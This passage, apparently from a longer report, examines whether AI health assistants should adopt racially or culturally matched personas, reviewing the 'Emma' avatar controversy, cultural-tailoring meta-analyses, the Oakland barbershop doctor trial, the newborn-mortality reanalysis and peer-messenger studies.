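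Emma is a harder case because its maker, Nuance Labs, had consent from the Black actress whose face and voice it uses. Nuance Labs released the persona on 9 November 2026, and within days Hill's *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (2026) reported a backlash. Emma is not an identity-matched persona, since every user sees the same face, but it tests whether consent and payment answer the complaint.

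Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts that the actress licensed her likeness, was paid and chose the name, but asks who at the company decided that the face should be Black. She also points out that a licence covers what a performer agrees to today, and does not settle what her likeness may be used to say in two years or who might own the company by then.

Courtney Goffney, the actress Emma is based on, sees it differently. She told Skinner (2026), in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, that she was happy to be that person and would consider similar work, though she wanted people to understand that she is "completely separate from Emma the AI avatar". Her consent is a good answer to the charge that Nuance Labs took her likeness. It can't settle whether a company should profit from a Black persona, since no single person can license the identity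 of a whole group. But a rule against such personas would also have denied a Black performer a job she wanted, so critics who speak for the community have to address the views of members who disagree.

Another reply is to put the community in charge. Aisha, the Onyx Impact chatbot that Diallo describes, is one attempt to build from Black material. Attiah doubts that this is enough. She said in WUSF's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* that she did not know whether hiring more Black creators to make better Black bots was the answer, and that she would generally prefer humans.

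Her preference is a reason to fund people first, but it does not show that a community wrongs itself by building its own persona. The ownership objection depends on who writes the persona, profits from it and controls it. It applies fully to a company that invents a Black character to raise engagement. It applies much less to a clinic that pays local men to write Marcus, gives them a share of any income and lets them shut him down, though anything Marcus said about his own blood pressure would still be false.

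## Middle views: match language and knowledge, or let users and communities choose

Two middle positions would keep what is useful about a familiar assistant without letting the clinic impose Marcus's invented past on patients. On the first, the clinic should match the patient's language and learn his circumstances, but never suggest that the assistant belongs to his community. On the second, a persona is acceptable if the patient picks it, or if his community builds and controls it. The two views agree about many cases but differ when a patient asks for Marcus, including his life story. The clinic should refuse that request on the first view but could grant it on the second.

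### Surface and deep tailoring

The first view draws on public health, where workers were adapting leaflets and courses for particular communities long before chatbots were common. Resnicow and colleagues (1999) divided this work into two levels in *Cultural sensitivity in public health*. Surface tailoring matches materials to the audience's visible features, such as language, food and faces. Deep tailoring addresses the values, family arrangements, history and living conditions that influence the behaviour in question.

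*Smart Walk*, a phone-based exercise programme for African American women, was matched to its users both on the surface and at a deeper level. On the surface, its pictures showed African American women exercising, and a member of the local community presented its videos. At the deeper level, it addressed worries about hair care and body shape, which can put someone off exercise however friendly the presenter is.

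The usual theory is that surface tailoring gets people to accept a programme and deep tailoring makes it work. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* repeats this theory but reports that most of the changes its team could manage were surface ones, such as showing local food and climate. Adapting the videos to each country's family structures and household economics would have taken far more work.

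Marcus's face is surface tailoring. Breckin, Sattar and colleagues (2026) put matching staff to participants by ethnicity at this level in *Cultural Adaptations of Healthcare Interventions*. The patient's everyday language and the address of the barbershop belong there too. Deep tailoring would start from the reason the patient skips his pills, which might be a side effect he doesn't want to discuss or the way the clinic once treated his father.

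The first view's line between what can and can't be true of a machine is therefore different from the public-health distinction. Software can use a dialect correctly and know when the barbershop is open, but it cannot be a Black man. The first view does take from public health the idea that the content of the advice matters more than the messenger's looks, but even that idea is hard to apply. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a review of published guidance, calls the distinction "rather theoretical" and found no document that explained how to sort a given change into one level or the other.

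### Whether adapted programmes work better

Researchers have pooled trials of adapted programmes several times. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) combined 78 studies with almost 14,000 participants, 95% of them people of colour. *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* (Arundell, Barnett and colleagues, 2021) combined 51 randomised trials of therapy. *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) pooled 13 trials of websites, apps and text messages, which are the closest to the clinic's assistant.

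All three report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the adapted programme had better results.

| Review | What the comparison group received | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | No programme | 0.81 |
| | Another active treatment without a set manual | 0.60 |
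| | A different treatment with a set manual | 0.45 |
| | The same programme, unadapted (nine studies) | 0.52 |
| Arundell and colleagues | A waiting list or nothing | 0.85 |
| | An active treatment | 0.43 |
| Balci and colleagues | An active comparison, up to five months | 0.10, not significant |
| | An active comparison, six months or more | 0.20, not significant |

The largest effects come from comparisons with no treatment, which mostly show that therapy is better than waiting. Only a comparison with the unadapted version of the same programme isolates the effect of the adaptation. The g of 0.52 in that comparison means that the average person in the adapted version did better than about 70% of people in the original. That is a worthwhile gain, but it rests on nine studies, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.90. Hall and colleagues also saw signs that studies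 with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Benefits may also depend on the condition. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, which pooled 16 articles, found a significant improvement in anxiety but not in depression.

The digital results are weaker and harder to interpret. Balci and colleagues found one clear benefit, a g of 0.48 for physical activity, from three trials with 296 people. But the comparison groups in those trials received only an activity tracker or material on other health topics, so the result partly reflects the effect of having any exercise programme at all. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* describes another review, which covered 55 studies of digital tools for mental disorders. None of those studies compared the adapted tool with the original.

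In Hall and colleagues' review, American studies that deliberately matched therapists and clients by ethnicity had an average effect of 0.63, compared with 0.65 for studies that didn't. This weakens the case for Marcus, but it's a narrow test, because the unmatched studies also employed therapists of colour, so some of their clients probably had a match by chance.

Arundell and colleagues separated changes to the therapist, to the content and to the organisation of care, such as where and for how long people receive treatment. Only the organisational changes were associated with significantly larger effects, 0.76 against 0.39 in trials without them. Part of that gap probably comes from the comparison groups, since 17 of the 32 trials with organisational changes used a waiting list or no treatment, compared with four of the other 19. Trials of self-help programmes are more useful for the first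 view because these programmes have no therapist to match. Nine trials of adapted self-help had an average effect of 0.71, and the two that used an active comparison averaged 0.57.

The advantage of deep tailoring over surface tailoring is less certain than the theory suggests. In *Parent Training Programs for Ethnic Minorities* (2016), van Mourik, Crone and colleagues rated 18 trials of parenting courses by their level of tailoring. The simple average of the effects they list, on a scale close to g, is 0.64 for the seven deep courses and 0.26 for the nine surface ones. But five of the seven deep trials had 35 or fewer people in each group, and small trials tend to exaggerate effects. Among the larger trials, the averages are 0.34 for two deep courses and 0.28 for six surface ones. *Promising Directions*, a review of programmes for people with advanced cancer, found that adding deep tailoring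 to surface tailoring improved quality of life but no other outcome.

Adapting a programme to its audience probably helps, though by an uncertain amount, and nothing in this evidence suggests that the helper's ethnicity accounts for the gain. This favours the first view over a persona like Marcus. But the trials tested whole programmes, and hardly any involved a conversation with a machine, so they don't show that an assistant with the right dialect and local knowledge would lower anyone's blood pressure.

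### When language and knowledge imply membership

The main problem with the first view is that people infer group membership from the features its supporters want to keep, as some users did with the Spanish-speaking coach Katherine and the chatbot that wrote in Roman Urdu. *Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design* (Feijóo-García, Wrenn and colleagues, 2024) cites an older experiment in which African American children identified a character's ethnicity from its dialect alone. The patient could likewise falsely conclude from the assistant's speech that a Black man is texting him, even with the biography left out.

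Knowledge can have the same effect. In the clinic's example, the version with local knowledge mentions how the clinic has "treated folks around here", and "around here" places the speaker in the neighbourhood. The clinic could instead write "Some people in this area have had bad experiences with the clinic" without leaving out anything the patient needs.

Defenders of the first view can answer part of this by pointing out that language and knowledge are useful even without the false belief. A patient who knows he is texting a machine still benefits from sentences he can follow and from learning where he can get his blood pressure checked on Saturday. He benefits much less from being told that the machine once skipped its own pills. The clinic can therefore keep the useful features and correct the false belief by introducing the assistant as software and having it answer truthfully when he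 asks what it is.

The reply supports using plain, everyday English better than it supports using a marked dialect. A patient who is more comfortable in Spanish may need Spanish to understand his dosage, but one who reads Standard American English without difficulty doesn't need African American English, so the dialect would be there mainly for its social effect. A defender could have the assistant use a dialect only after the patient asks for it, but that partly adopts the second view.

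### Letting the user choose

Feijóo-García and colleagues ran the largest study of what people build when they design the character themselves. They asked 481 computer science students at the University of Florida to design a virtual human, a talking animated character, for conversations about mental health. The students set its age, gender, ethnicity and place of origin, then picked faces and voices from a catalogue. About 61% gave it their own ethnicity, 73% their own gender and 77% their own country.

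Many made characters that differed from them in age or gender. Two-thirds made the character more than five years older than they were. Among women, 90% chose a female character, while only 62% of men chose a male one. Fewer than one in ten said they picked a voice because it resembled their own, and far more wanted one that was soothing or suited the face. The task also encouraged resemblance by telling them to design a character for a student "similar to them". Even so, an operator who gave every student a character of their own ethnicity would have overruled the choices of about four in ten.

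The study also tested whether a self-designed character persuades better. At least four days later, half of the students came back and watched a video of up to four minutes about keeping a gratitude journal. Some saw the character they had designed, and others saw a generic woman with a British accent. Their intention to keep a journal rose by about the same amount in every group. This result doesn't support the idea that people need a character in their own image before they will take advice, though a short video is a weak test of a relationship that might last months, and the study measured only intentions. The result also doesn't refute the second view, which rests on the patient's right to a say rather than on better health.

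### Letting the community build it

How much a community helps build a persona varies widely. The Black men who worked on ALEX commented on researchers' drafts, Amanda's young participants helped rewrite its lines, and Aisha's design started from Black sources. *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* similarly distinguishes between adapting an existing treatment and grounding one in a community's beliefs from the start, often with community leaders' help.

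Breckin and colleagues give the most practical account of how such work proceeds, though their example is a toolkit of guides and videos rather than a chatbot. It helps frail older people in Britain manage several medicines at home. To adapt it for people from South Asian backgrounds, the team first formed a group of older adults and representatives of local networks. The group discussed how families share responsibility for medicines, how people speak to doctors, and where religion matters. The team then reviewed the original toolkit with the group, made a pilot version and asked the group to check it. Breckin and colleagues also call for tests with the intended users, further revision and a formal trial.

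The same project shows how hard it is to represent a community. Its audience included people with roots in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal. The team translated the material into Urdu because about a quarter of Bradford's residents identify as Pakistani. That was a sensible use of a limited budget, but it does little to help an older woman who speaks only Bengali. The guide's eight steps also let the group influence the content, but none lets it withdraw the result.

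There is no good evidence yet that programmes grounded in a community work better than adaptations of existing ones. Hall and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 for the former and 0.69 for the latter, but only four studies tested community-grounded programmes, too few to show a real difference in either direction. The better argument for community control is that if Marcus turns out to be a caricature, the people he caricatures should be able to change him or shut him down without having to persuade the clinic first.

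### Choosing, assigning and guessing

Supporters of either middle view have to explain how the system learns what to match. The patient can tell the system, the clinic can decide, or the model can guess from what the patient writes.

| Route | Accuracy | Consent | If the match is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chooses | High for identity, since he knows his own; he may still prefer an adviser unlike himself | Explicit, but perhaps poorly informed | He can switch |
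| The operator assigns | Depends on the clinic's records and on how similar its patients are | None, unless the clinic asks | He may feel that the clinic has stereotyped him |
| The system infers | Depends on the cues and on how common the group is among users | None, and he may not notice | He may receive a stranger's persona and never learn why |

Guessing a user's identity is the hardest of these to defend. Yan and colleagues found that models react to cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, but such cues don't reliably identify a person. A White teacher might mention Kwanzaa while planning a lesson, and many Black users will never mention it.

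Even an accurate model makes many wrong matches when the group is a minority of users. Suppose a general health service has 1,000 users and 130 of them are Black, roughly the share in the US population. Its model recognises 90% of Black users and wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as Black. It would then give Marcus to 117 Black users and 87 others, so more than four in ten of the people who met Marcus would not be Black. These error rates are invented, but at any given error rates, the share of wrong matches rises as the group gets smaller.

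A correct guess can also do harm. A persona that matches someone's faith or sexuality could reveal it to anyone who picks up a shared phone, and some laws restrict inferring such traits. Language is the exception, because a system that replies in Spanish to a message in Spanish only has to recognise the language, and the user can immediately see what it did and correct it. People who hold the first view can accept that kind of inference without allowing the system to guess a user's race.

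### How much a choice is worth

The second view depends on consent, and a choice from a menu may be weak consent. The patient who taps on Marcus's picture probably doesn't know whether it will make him less likely to question a mistake about his pills. Choosing might add to the picture's influence, since people in Brandt and Wang's experiment felt more rapport with a bot after generating its avatar themselves.

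Telling people more at the start may not solve this. In the Florida study, one group's character began by stating its designer's age, gender, ethnicity and place of origin. A few minutes later, only 45% of that group correctly identified the designer's ethnicity and 42% the gender, even though the stated details matched their own. Many seem to have judged by the character's appearance instead. If people lose track of a plain statement within minutes, a notice on the first screen is unlikely to protect someone who texts Marcus for a year.

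Defenders can answer that this standard is too strict. People choose a doctor, a priest or a gym partner without knowing how much that person's manner will sway them, and nobody thinks this makes the choice invalid. A menu also shows patients more clearly than an assigned persona does that the character is made up, because they have just picked Marcus from four pictures. The clinic can make the choice better informed by including a version with no persona, saying in one sentence that people may trust a familiar face more than they should, and offering the menu again every few months.

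Marcus is only partly comparable to a doctor. A doctor has their own manner and answers to a professional body, while the clinic can test a hundred versions of Marcus and keep the one that patients obey most. A patient who agrees to the persona's face has not agreed to have it optimized for obedience. Community control could help if the people in charge could see what the clinic was testing and forbid it. But a committee cannot consent on behalf of a patient who dislikes the result, so the patient would still need a way to turn the persona off.

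A clinic that accepted both views could make the assistant plain-spoken, well informed about the neighbourhood and openly artificial by default. It could then let patients add a name, face or dialect from a set created by local people. The request for Marcus's life story would still be disputed, because the fiction could influence a patient's decision about whether to take his pill, even if he had asked for it.

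## What shared identity does between people

When a Black patient follows a Black doctor's advice more readily, the reason may be something that usually comes with shared race rather than shared race itself. The doctor may have treated more men like him, know more about his neighbourhood, or explain things in a way he finds easier to accept. The patient may also expect a fairer hearing. The clinic can quickly give Marcus a Black man's face, but not a Black man's experience. The face could be useful if people respond to the shared identity itself. But if they respond to what usually comes with it, the clinic would have to provide those things some other way, and software may not be able to provide all of them.

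### The Oakland trial

The trial by Alsan and colleagues is unusually helpful because it measured the effect of seeing a doctor's face separately from the effect of meeting him. In the autumn and winter of 2017–2018, recruiters approached men in 19 Black barbershops and two flea markets in and around Oakland, California. Health campaigns aimed at Black men often recruit in barbershops, according to *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

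More than 1,300 men filled in a questionnaire, usually in return for a discount on a haircut. The researchers gave each man a coupon for a free health check at a clinic they ran on 11 Saturdays, and offered him $50 for attending and a free ride if he needed one. About half came. Those who did were poorer and in worse health than the men who stayed away, and fewer had a regular doctor, so the trial reached the kind of patient that supporters of matching usually have in mind.

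Fourteen male doctors staffed the clinic, six of them Black and eight White or Asian. They knew that the project aimed to increase preventive care among Black men, but the researchers didn't tell them that it was also about the doctors' race. In a private room, a tablet randomly assigned each man a Black or a non-Black doctor. It showed a photograph of the doctor in a white coat and a short statement about his licence, which was the same for every doctor.

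The man then chose which services he wanted from this doctor. Four were screenings for blood pressure, body mass index (weight relative to height), diabetes and cholesterol, and the last two required a finger prick. The tablet also offered a flu shot, with a randomly chosen payment of $0, $5 or $10 for accepting it. Next he met the doctor, who encouraged him to accept every service, and he could change any of his choices.

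The table covers the 637 men in the main analysis. Differences are in percentage points, and the flu figures for non-Black doctors are for men who were offered no payment.

| Service | After the photo: chosen with a non-Black doctor | Difference with a Black doctor | After the meeting: chosen with a non-Black doctor | Difference with a Black doctor | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
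|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56% | +2.5 | 72% | +10.7 | 25% |
| Body mass index | 50% | +2.3 | 60% | +16.1 | 22% |
| Diabetes | 37% | +5.0 | 42% | +20.4 | 4% |
| Cholesterol | 35% | +1.0 | 36% | +25.6 | 2% |
| Flu shot | 20% | −0.9 | 18% | +10.0 | 5% |

The last column refers to the differences after the meeting. The researchers had to allow for the small number of doctors, since one charming doctor could sway dozens of patients. They went through all 3,003 ways to pick six of the 14 doctors, treated each six as if they had been the Black doctors, and counted how often the two groups differed by at least as much as the real ones did.

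The photograph made no significant difference to any choice. This comes close to testing an appearance cue on its own, although each man also expected to meet the pictured doctor a few minutes later. A face may still have some effect. For diabetes screening, for example, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 14.

After the meeting, the share of the four screenings that men chose was on average 18 percentage points higher with Black doctors than with non-Black doctors. Non-Black doctors persuaded some men to have their blood pressure and body mass index checked, but hardly changed anyone's mind about the blood tests for diabetes and cholesterol. Taken alone, the differences between the two groups of doctors on the simpler checks could well be chance, but the differences on the blood tests are less likely to be.

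Either payment also raised acceptance of the flu shot after the meeting by about 22 percentage points, more than twice the effect of having a Black doctor. But the two were not interchangeable, because Black doctors persuaded about a quarter of the men who had first refused the shot even when offered payment.

### What changed in the consulting room

Alsan and colleagues attribute the result to better communication. The doctors only explained the tests and carried out the ones each man chose, so differences in diagnostic skill had little chance to affect the result. The gap was widest for tests that involve blood, which presumably require more trust in the doctor. Fifty men had said beforehand that they did not trust doctors at all to make decisions for them. After meeting a Black doctor, these men were 14 points more likely to accept the more invasive services than the men who trusted doctors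 completely.

The written records give some idea of what happened. One patient wrote that his Black doctor "talked me into getting a flu shot" and mentioned conspiracy theories. The doctors often noted that a man had refused at first and agreed after counselling. Many of those who refused said they would get the test from their regular doctor. In the non-Black doctors' notes, 60% of the references to a regular doctor were excuses of this kind, compared with 14% in the Black doctors' notes.

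The direct measurements of communication are much less convincing. Men with Black doctors were 10 percentage points more likely to raise other health issues, but the margin of error was so wide that the true difference could be zero or negative. The same was true of how often doctors wrote down something notable about the patient. The researchers acknowledge this imprecision. Communication is therefore a plausible explanation, but the trial supports it mainly through evidence against other explanations.

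Differences in the doctors' ability do not seem to explain the gap. The Black doctors' credentials were no stronger, since all eight non-Black doctors were specialists in internal medicine, compared with four of the six Black doctors. Patients rated both groups at about 4.8 out of 5. A gap of about 11 points remained even without the most persuasive Black doctor and the least persuasive non-Black one. Effort does not seem to explain the gap either. Black doctors spent about four minutes longer with each patient, but most of that time went to carrying out the extra tests.

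Frakes and Gruber (2025), in *The Effect of Provider Diversity on Racial Health Disparities*, raise an objection that these checks don't fully answer. The trial had almost no White patients, so it can't show whether the same Black doctors would have persuaded patients of any race. Twelve people from other backgrounds were also recruited, and they were 20 points less likely to choose invasive services with a Black doctor. A true effect of matching would produce this pattern, but the sample is too small to be confident in it.

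For Marcus, the most important alternative explanation is the doctors' experience with Black patients. Four of the six Black doctors normally saw at least five Black men a week, compared with three of the eight non-Black doctors. In the researchers' analysis, a doctor's race predicted his results much better than this experience did. But with only 14 doctors, no analysis can reliably separate the two. A White doctor who had spent 20 years in a Black neighbourhood might have done nearly as well.

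The researchers also checked whether patients responded to a doctor of similar age or education, and found no sign that they did. This is some evidence that not every kind of resemblance affects patients, although the trial didn't assign doctors by age or education.

The Oakland trial covered a single visit and only preventive care. The researchers estimate that Black doctors could close 19% of the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and White men, but this assumes that everyone with a bad result gets treatment and sticks to it. The clinic's patient already knows that his blood pressure is high. His difficulty is taking a pill every day for years, which no one had to do for the trial.

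### The newborn study and its missing variable

The best-known claim that a racial match saves lives came from records of about 1.8 million births in Florida between 1992 and 2015. Among Black newborns, 0.9% died in hospital under White doctors and 0.4% under Black doctors. Among White newborns, 0.3% died whatever the doctor's race. Adjusting for insurance, the hospital, the individual doctor and the 65 most common diagnoses reduced the benefit of a match to 0.13 percentage points, which was still about a sixth of the death rate among Black newborns. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson mentioned the finding in her dissent from the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in university admissions.

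If the finding had held, a match could help without rapport between doctor and patient, because a newborn can't trust a doctor, follow advice or feel understood. The benefit would have had to come from something the doctors did differently or from how they dealt with the parents.

Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, obtained the same records and reproduced the result, but found that the original analysis had not adjusted for birth weight under 1,500 grams. In the United States in 2007, babies below that weight made up 3.3% of Black newborns but 81% of deaths among Black newborns. The original analysis adjusted for the 65 most common diagnosis codes, including one for nappy rash, but the hospital records divide very low birth weight among 30 codes, none common enough to be included.

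This omission mattered because 3.4% of the Black newborns attended by White doctors were this small, compared with 1.4% of those attended by Black doctors. Those attended by White doctors were therefore more likely to die, whoever looked after them.

The figures in the reanalysis show roughly how much this matters:

1. A weight under 1,500 grams raised a baby's risk of death by about 18 percentage points, whatever the doctor's race.
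2. Among babies with White doctors, Black newborns were 2.3 percentage points more likely than White newborns to be this small. Among babies with Black doctors, they were only 0.2 points more likely.
3. The difference between those two gaps is 2.1 points. Multiplying it by the 18-point risk gives about 0.38 percentage points of mortality.

The unadjusted benefit of a match was 0.49 points, so birth weight alone could account for more than three-quarters of it. Borjas and VerBruggen then reran the full analysis with a single marker for very low birth weight in place of the 65 diagnoses. The estimated benefit fell from 0.136 points to 0.033, and when they used all 30 weight codes it fell to 0.014. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

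The first of those estimates is still compatible with a small benefit, up to about 0.1 points, but the Florida records are no longer much evidence for one. Other studies that compare patients who happened to have a matching doctor with patients who didn't could have the same problem, because the two groups may have differed before any doctor saw them.

### Black patients in the US military

Frakes and Gruber studied adults with high blood pressure, diabetes, high cholesterol or clogged arteries, who were much more like the clinic's patient. All belonged to the US Military Health System, which covers 9.6 million serving personnel, retirees and family members. Military doctors are also patients in the system, so its records show their race.

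The study uses the fact that military families often move. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient both move from a base with few Black providers to one with more. If the new base has a better pharmacy, both should benefit. If the Black patient's health improves more than the White patient's, the extra improvement may come from the change in providers. Frakes and Gruber made this comparison across almost 200,000 patient records, counting a patient once for each of the four conditions.

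When a move raised the share of Black providers by seven percentage points, mortality among Black patients fell by 0.19 percentage points relative to other patients, or about 18% of the sample's average death rate. Black patients also collected about three more days' worth of medication. Mortality among non-Black patients did not rise.

The results suggest that patients' own decisions played a part. Refills depend largely on the patient, and they increased with more Black providers among people already taking medication. Having more Black providers made little difference to whether people started a prescription. Planned caesarean births increased among Black women relative to others, but unplanned ones did not. In emergency rooms, where staff make most of the decisions, having more Black providers did not affect the amount of care or deaths. Frakes and Gruber conclude that trust and communication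 probably matter more than bias or ignorance among providers.

Some Black patients saw only non-Black military providers for these conditions, both before and after their move, yet gained about as much as everyone else, which complicates the case for matching. Frakes and Gruber suggest that non-Black staff may learn from Black colleagues how to talk to Black patients, or may become less biased. Patients may also trust the whole system more when they see Black staff in it.

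The advocacy group Do No Harm, quoted in Fox News' *Ivy League professor warns elite schools are trying to ‘wait out’ Trump*, objects that the study does not test whether Black patients do better with Black doctors. This is largely true, so it would be a mistake to cite the 18% as the effect of seeing a Black doctor. Frakes and Gruber measured the effect of a more diverse workforce because they consider that question more useful for policy.

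The size of the effect is a bigger worry. If a seven-percentage-point increase in the share of Black providers cuts mortality by 0.19 points, then going from none to all would cut it by 2.7 points, which is more than the roughly 1% of patients who died. Frakes and Gruber treat this as a sign that much of the benefit spreads through colleagues and communities. It could also mean the estimate is too high, or that something else about the bases contributed. The measured changes in behaviour and health were small by comparison. For example, systolic blood pressure (the first number in a reading) fell by only about 0.3 points.

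Frakes and Gruber looked hard for other causes. Local income, education and hospital capacity made almost no difference to the result, and the effect was weaker among patients who lived far from the base. This makes it less likely that the whole finding is spurious, but the reason for the effect is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Racial Concordance and the Quality of Medical Care* (2022), attributed 55% to 69% of the fall in deaths to better use of medication. The final version attributes 31% to it and leaves the rest unexplained.

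### A test with gender

Researchers have also studied identities other than race this way. The economists Cabral and Dillender examined disputed claims by injured workers in Texas, where the system assigns each worker an examining doctor more or less at random. Because the doctor and worker don't choose each other, the study avoids the problem that undermined the newborn result.

Women who saw a female doctor were 5.2% more likely to be found disabled than women who saw a male doctor, after allowing for the same difference among men. They also received 8.6% more in benefits. Men gained nothing from seeing a male doctor.

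The doctor and patient shared only their gender, and they met for an examination, not continuing care. The study measured the doctor's judgment, not the patient's willingness to follow advice. Female doctors may have believed women's accounts more readily, or women may have described their symptoms more fully to them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations or show which doctors were more accurate. But it suggests that a patient may sometimes have good reason to expect a fairer hearing from someone like herself.

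### What the reviews found

The wider literature is large and mostly weaker than these studies. *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health* covers 31 publications from 2015 to 2026, of which 22 report original evidence. Fourteen dealt with communication and trust, but only eight with clinical outcomes. Most reported at least one favourable association, which is a lenient standard because a study that tests ten associations needs only one to be favourable.

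Most of the studies were also observational. A patient who seeks out a Black doctor may already care more about his health, or have better insurance, than one who takes the first available appointment. One study of 314 people found that doctors were more likely to recommend a knee replacement to patients of their own race. Another, based on a national survey, found that patients' ratings of communication depended more on the patients' own race than on whether the doctor shared it.

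Earlier work was similarly mixed. Alsan and colleagues cite a 2009 review of 30 observational studies that found the evidence inconclusive. *The promise and limits of racial/ethnic concordance in physician-patient interaction* (2006), which used nationally representative data with extra Black and Latino respondents, found limited effects overall, though having a physician of the same race or ethnicity mattered more to some people than to others.

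*A Review of Reviews Assessing Patient–Provider Racial and Ethnic Concordance* describes decades of largely inconclusive research in mental health, where a match might seem most likely to help because therapy consists almost entirely of conversation. In one study, patients in programmes designed for their ethnic group returned more often and stayed longer than those in mainstream programmes, but such programmes can differ in much more than the therapist's background. Another study compared matched and unmatched pairs in outpatient clinics and found no significant difference in how patient-centred the communication was. This result does not support the mechanism the Oakland researchers favour, although it comes from a different kind of care.

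Part of the inconsistency may come from what studies count as a match. The 2026 review notes that "Black" covers both people whose ancestors were enslaved in the United States and recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean, and that most studies don't distinguish between them. A doctor who grew up in Lagos and a patient who grew up in Oakland would count as a match, though they may have little history in common and the doctor may know no more about the patient's neighbourhood than a White colleague does.

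### Barbers, neighbours and other peer messengers

Peer messengers also help separate the effects of identity from those of expertise, because many of them have no medical training. The clinic's barber on Fifth has real counterparts in a 2018 trial led by the cardiologist Ronald Victor, which enrolled 319 Black men with high blood pressure at 52 Black-owned barbershops in the Los Angeles area. In some shops, the barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist who visited the shop and could prescribe medication. In the others, they encouraged customers to adopt healthier habits and see a doctor.

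After six months, average systolic blood pressure had fallen by 27 points in the shops with pharmacists and by nine points in the others. About 64% of the men in the first group had a reading below 130 over 80, compared with 12% in the second.

Both groups had a trusted messenger, so supporters of matched personas can't take the result as proof that one works. The barbers, shops and shared community were much the same in both, and the difference of about 18 points came from bringing a pharmacist with prescribing powers into the shop. The nine-point fall in the other shops isn't clear evidence that the barbers helped either, because no group went without them, and people chosen for high readings tend to have lower ones the next time. The barbers may well have been the reason customers were willing to talk to a pharmacist at all, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

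Alsan also worked on two large trials of COVID-19 video messages that better isolated the effect of the speaker's race. In May 2020, Black and Latino adults watched short videos recorded by doctors of different backgrounds. Black viewers who saw a Black doctor asked for about 8% more links to further information than those who saw a doctor of another race. The second trial, later that year, included more than 18,000 Black and White adults without a college degree. The videos improved their knowledge of COVID-19, with no detectable difference by the doctor's race.

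The viewers never spoke to these doctors, so the videos are more like the Oakland photograph than the Oakland meeting. The results are also similar to those for the photograph. A matching face and voice had a small effect in one trial and no detectable effect in the other.

A later experiment by Alsan and the economist Sarah Eichmeyer compared doctors with laypeople as messengers. Black and White men without a college education watched videos recommending the flu vaccine. Laypeople of the viewer's own race were the most effective, especially among the men least willing to have the vaccine. Doctors know more about vaccines, but they are further from these men in education and income, which may weaken the effect of a shared race. Designers who match a persona's race to the user's but also make it look like a doctor, as ALEX's team did with his lab coat, may therefore lose some of the benefit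 of the match.

Community health workers combine a shared background with months of practical help. In a 2018 trial led by the physician Shreya Kangovi, 592 low-income patients in Philadelphia set health goals, and about half also had six months of support from a worker from a similar community, who might help with food, housing or getting to an appointment. Patients' ratings of their own physical health improved by about the same amount in both groups, but those with a health worker spent less than half as many days in hospital over the six months. No group received the same help from an outsider, so the trial can't show how much the shared background contributed.

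Peer support in mental health relies on a shared illness instead of a shared race. A 2014 review of 18 trials, led by Brynmor Lloyd-Evans, found some benefits for hope and recovery among people with severe mental illness but little evidence that peer support reduced hospital stays. Many of the trials had weaknesses that could have exaggerated the benefits. These results modestly support the idea behind the chatbot by Oh and colleagues, which tells users that it has been through something similar. But the peer supporters in the trials really had been ill and could answer follow-up questions about it from memory.

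### Which of these benefits a machine could provide

These studies rarely show that shared identity does anything by itself. The Oakland photograph and the COVID-19 videos came closest to testing an identity cue alone, and they had little effect. Effects were larger when people could talk, when a doctor had discretion over a decision, or when someone provided practical help. One Oakland patient wrote that he was "really excited about the black male doctors", and that pleasure may be valuable in itself, but it doesn't seem to have changed what men chose before they met the doctors.

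Researchers don't agree on what accounts for the larger effects. *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard* describes the evidence on mechanisms as inconclusive, with some mixed support for communication, trust and less biased treatment. The table lists four possible mechanisms and whether an AI system could have each of them.

| Mechanism | Evidence between people | Could a machine have it? |
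|---|---|---|
| Communication: the adviser understands the patient's worries and answers them in terms he accepts | The Oakland effect appeared only after the meeting, but direct measures of communication were imprecise | Mostly. It can adjust its wording and answer questions for as long as the patient likes, though he may not confide in it |
| Shared knowledge: the adviser knows the patient's circumstances and why he might be wary | Black doctors in Oakland had more experience with Black patients; in the military, non-Black staff may have learned from Black colleagues | Yes for facts that the clinic supplies and keeps up to date; no for knowledge gained by living through something |
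| Expected fair treatment: the patient thinks that the adviser will believe him and judge him fairly | Women in Texas received more favourable decisions from female doctors; distrustful men in Oakland responded strongly to Black doctors | Partly. The clinic can test whether it treats groups alike and publish the results, but its face is no evidence that it does |
| Accountability to a community: people the adviser lives among can hold him responsible for bad advice | Barbers and community health workers often have it, but none of these trials tested it separately | Not by itself. The clinic can answer for it, and local people can have the power to change it or shut it down |

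People who would match only language and knowledge are right that the first two mechanisms need no persona. Fair treatment is harder, because the system may not behave as the patient expects. With a human doctor, race is at least a rough clue to how well the doctor will understand him. A patient who has often felt better understood by Black doctors has some reason to expect the same from the next one, since a Black doctor is more likely to have had experiences like his. He will sometimes be wrong, as he might be about the doctor from Lagos.

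A designer can break that connection. The clinic could put Marcus's face on a model that knows nothing about the neighbourhood and gives Black patients worse advice, or leave it off a model that is well informed and fair. The patient could then learn almost nothing about the software from the face, even though shared identity worked tolerably well as a clue with people.

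## Whether matching works when the other party is a machine

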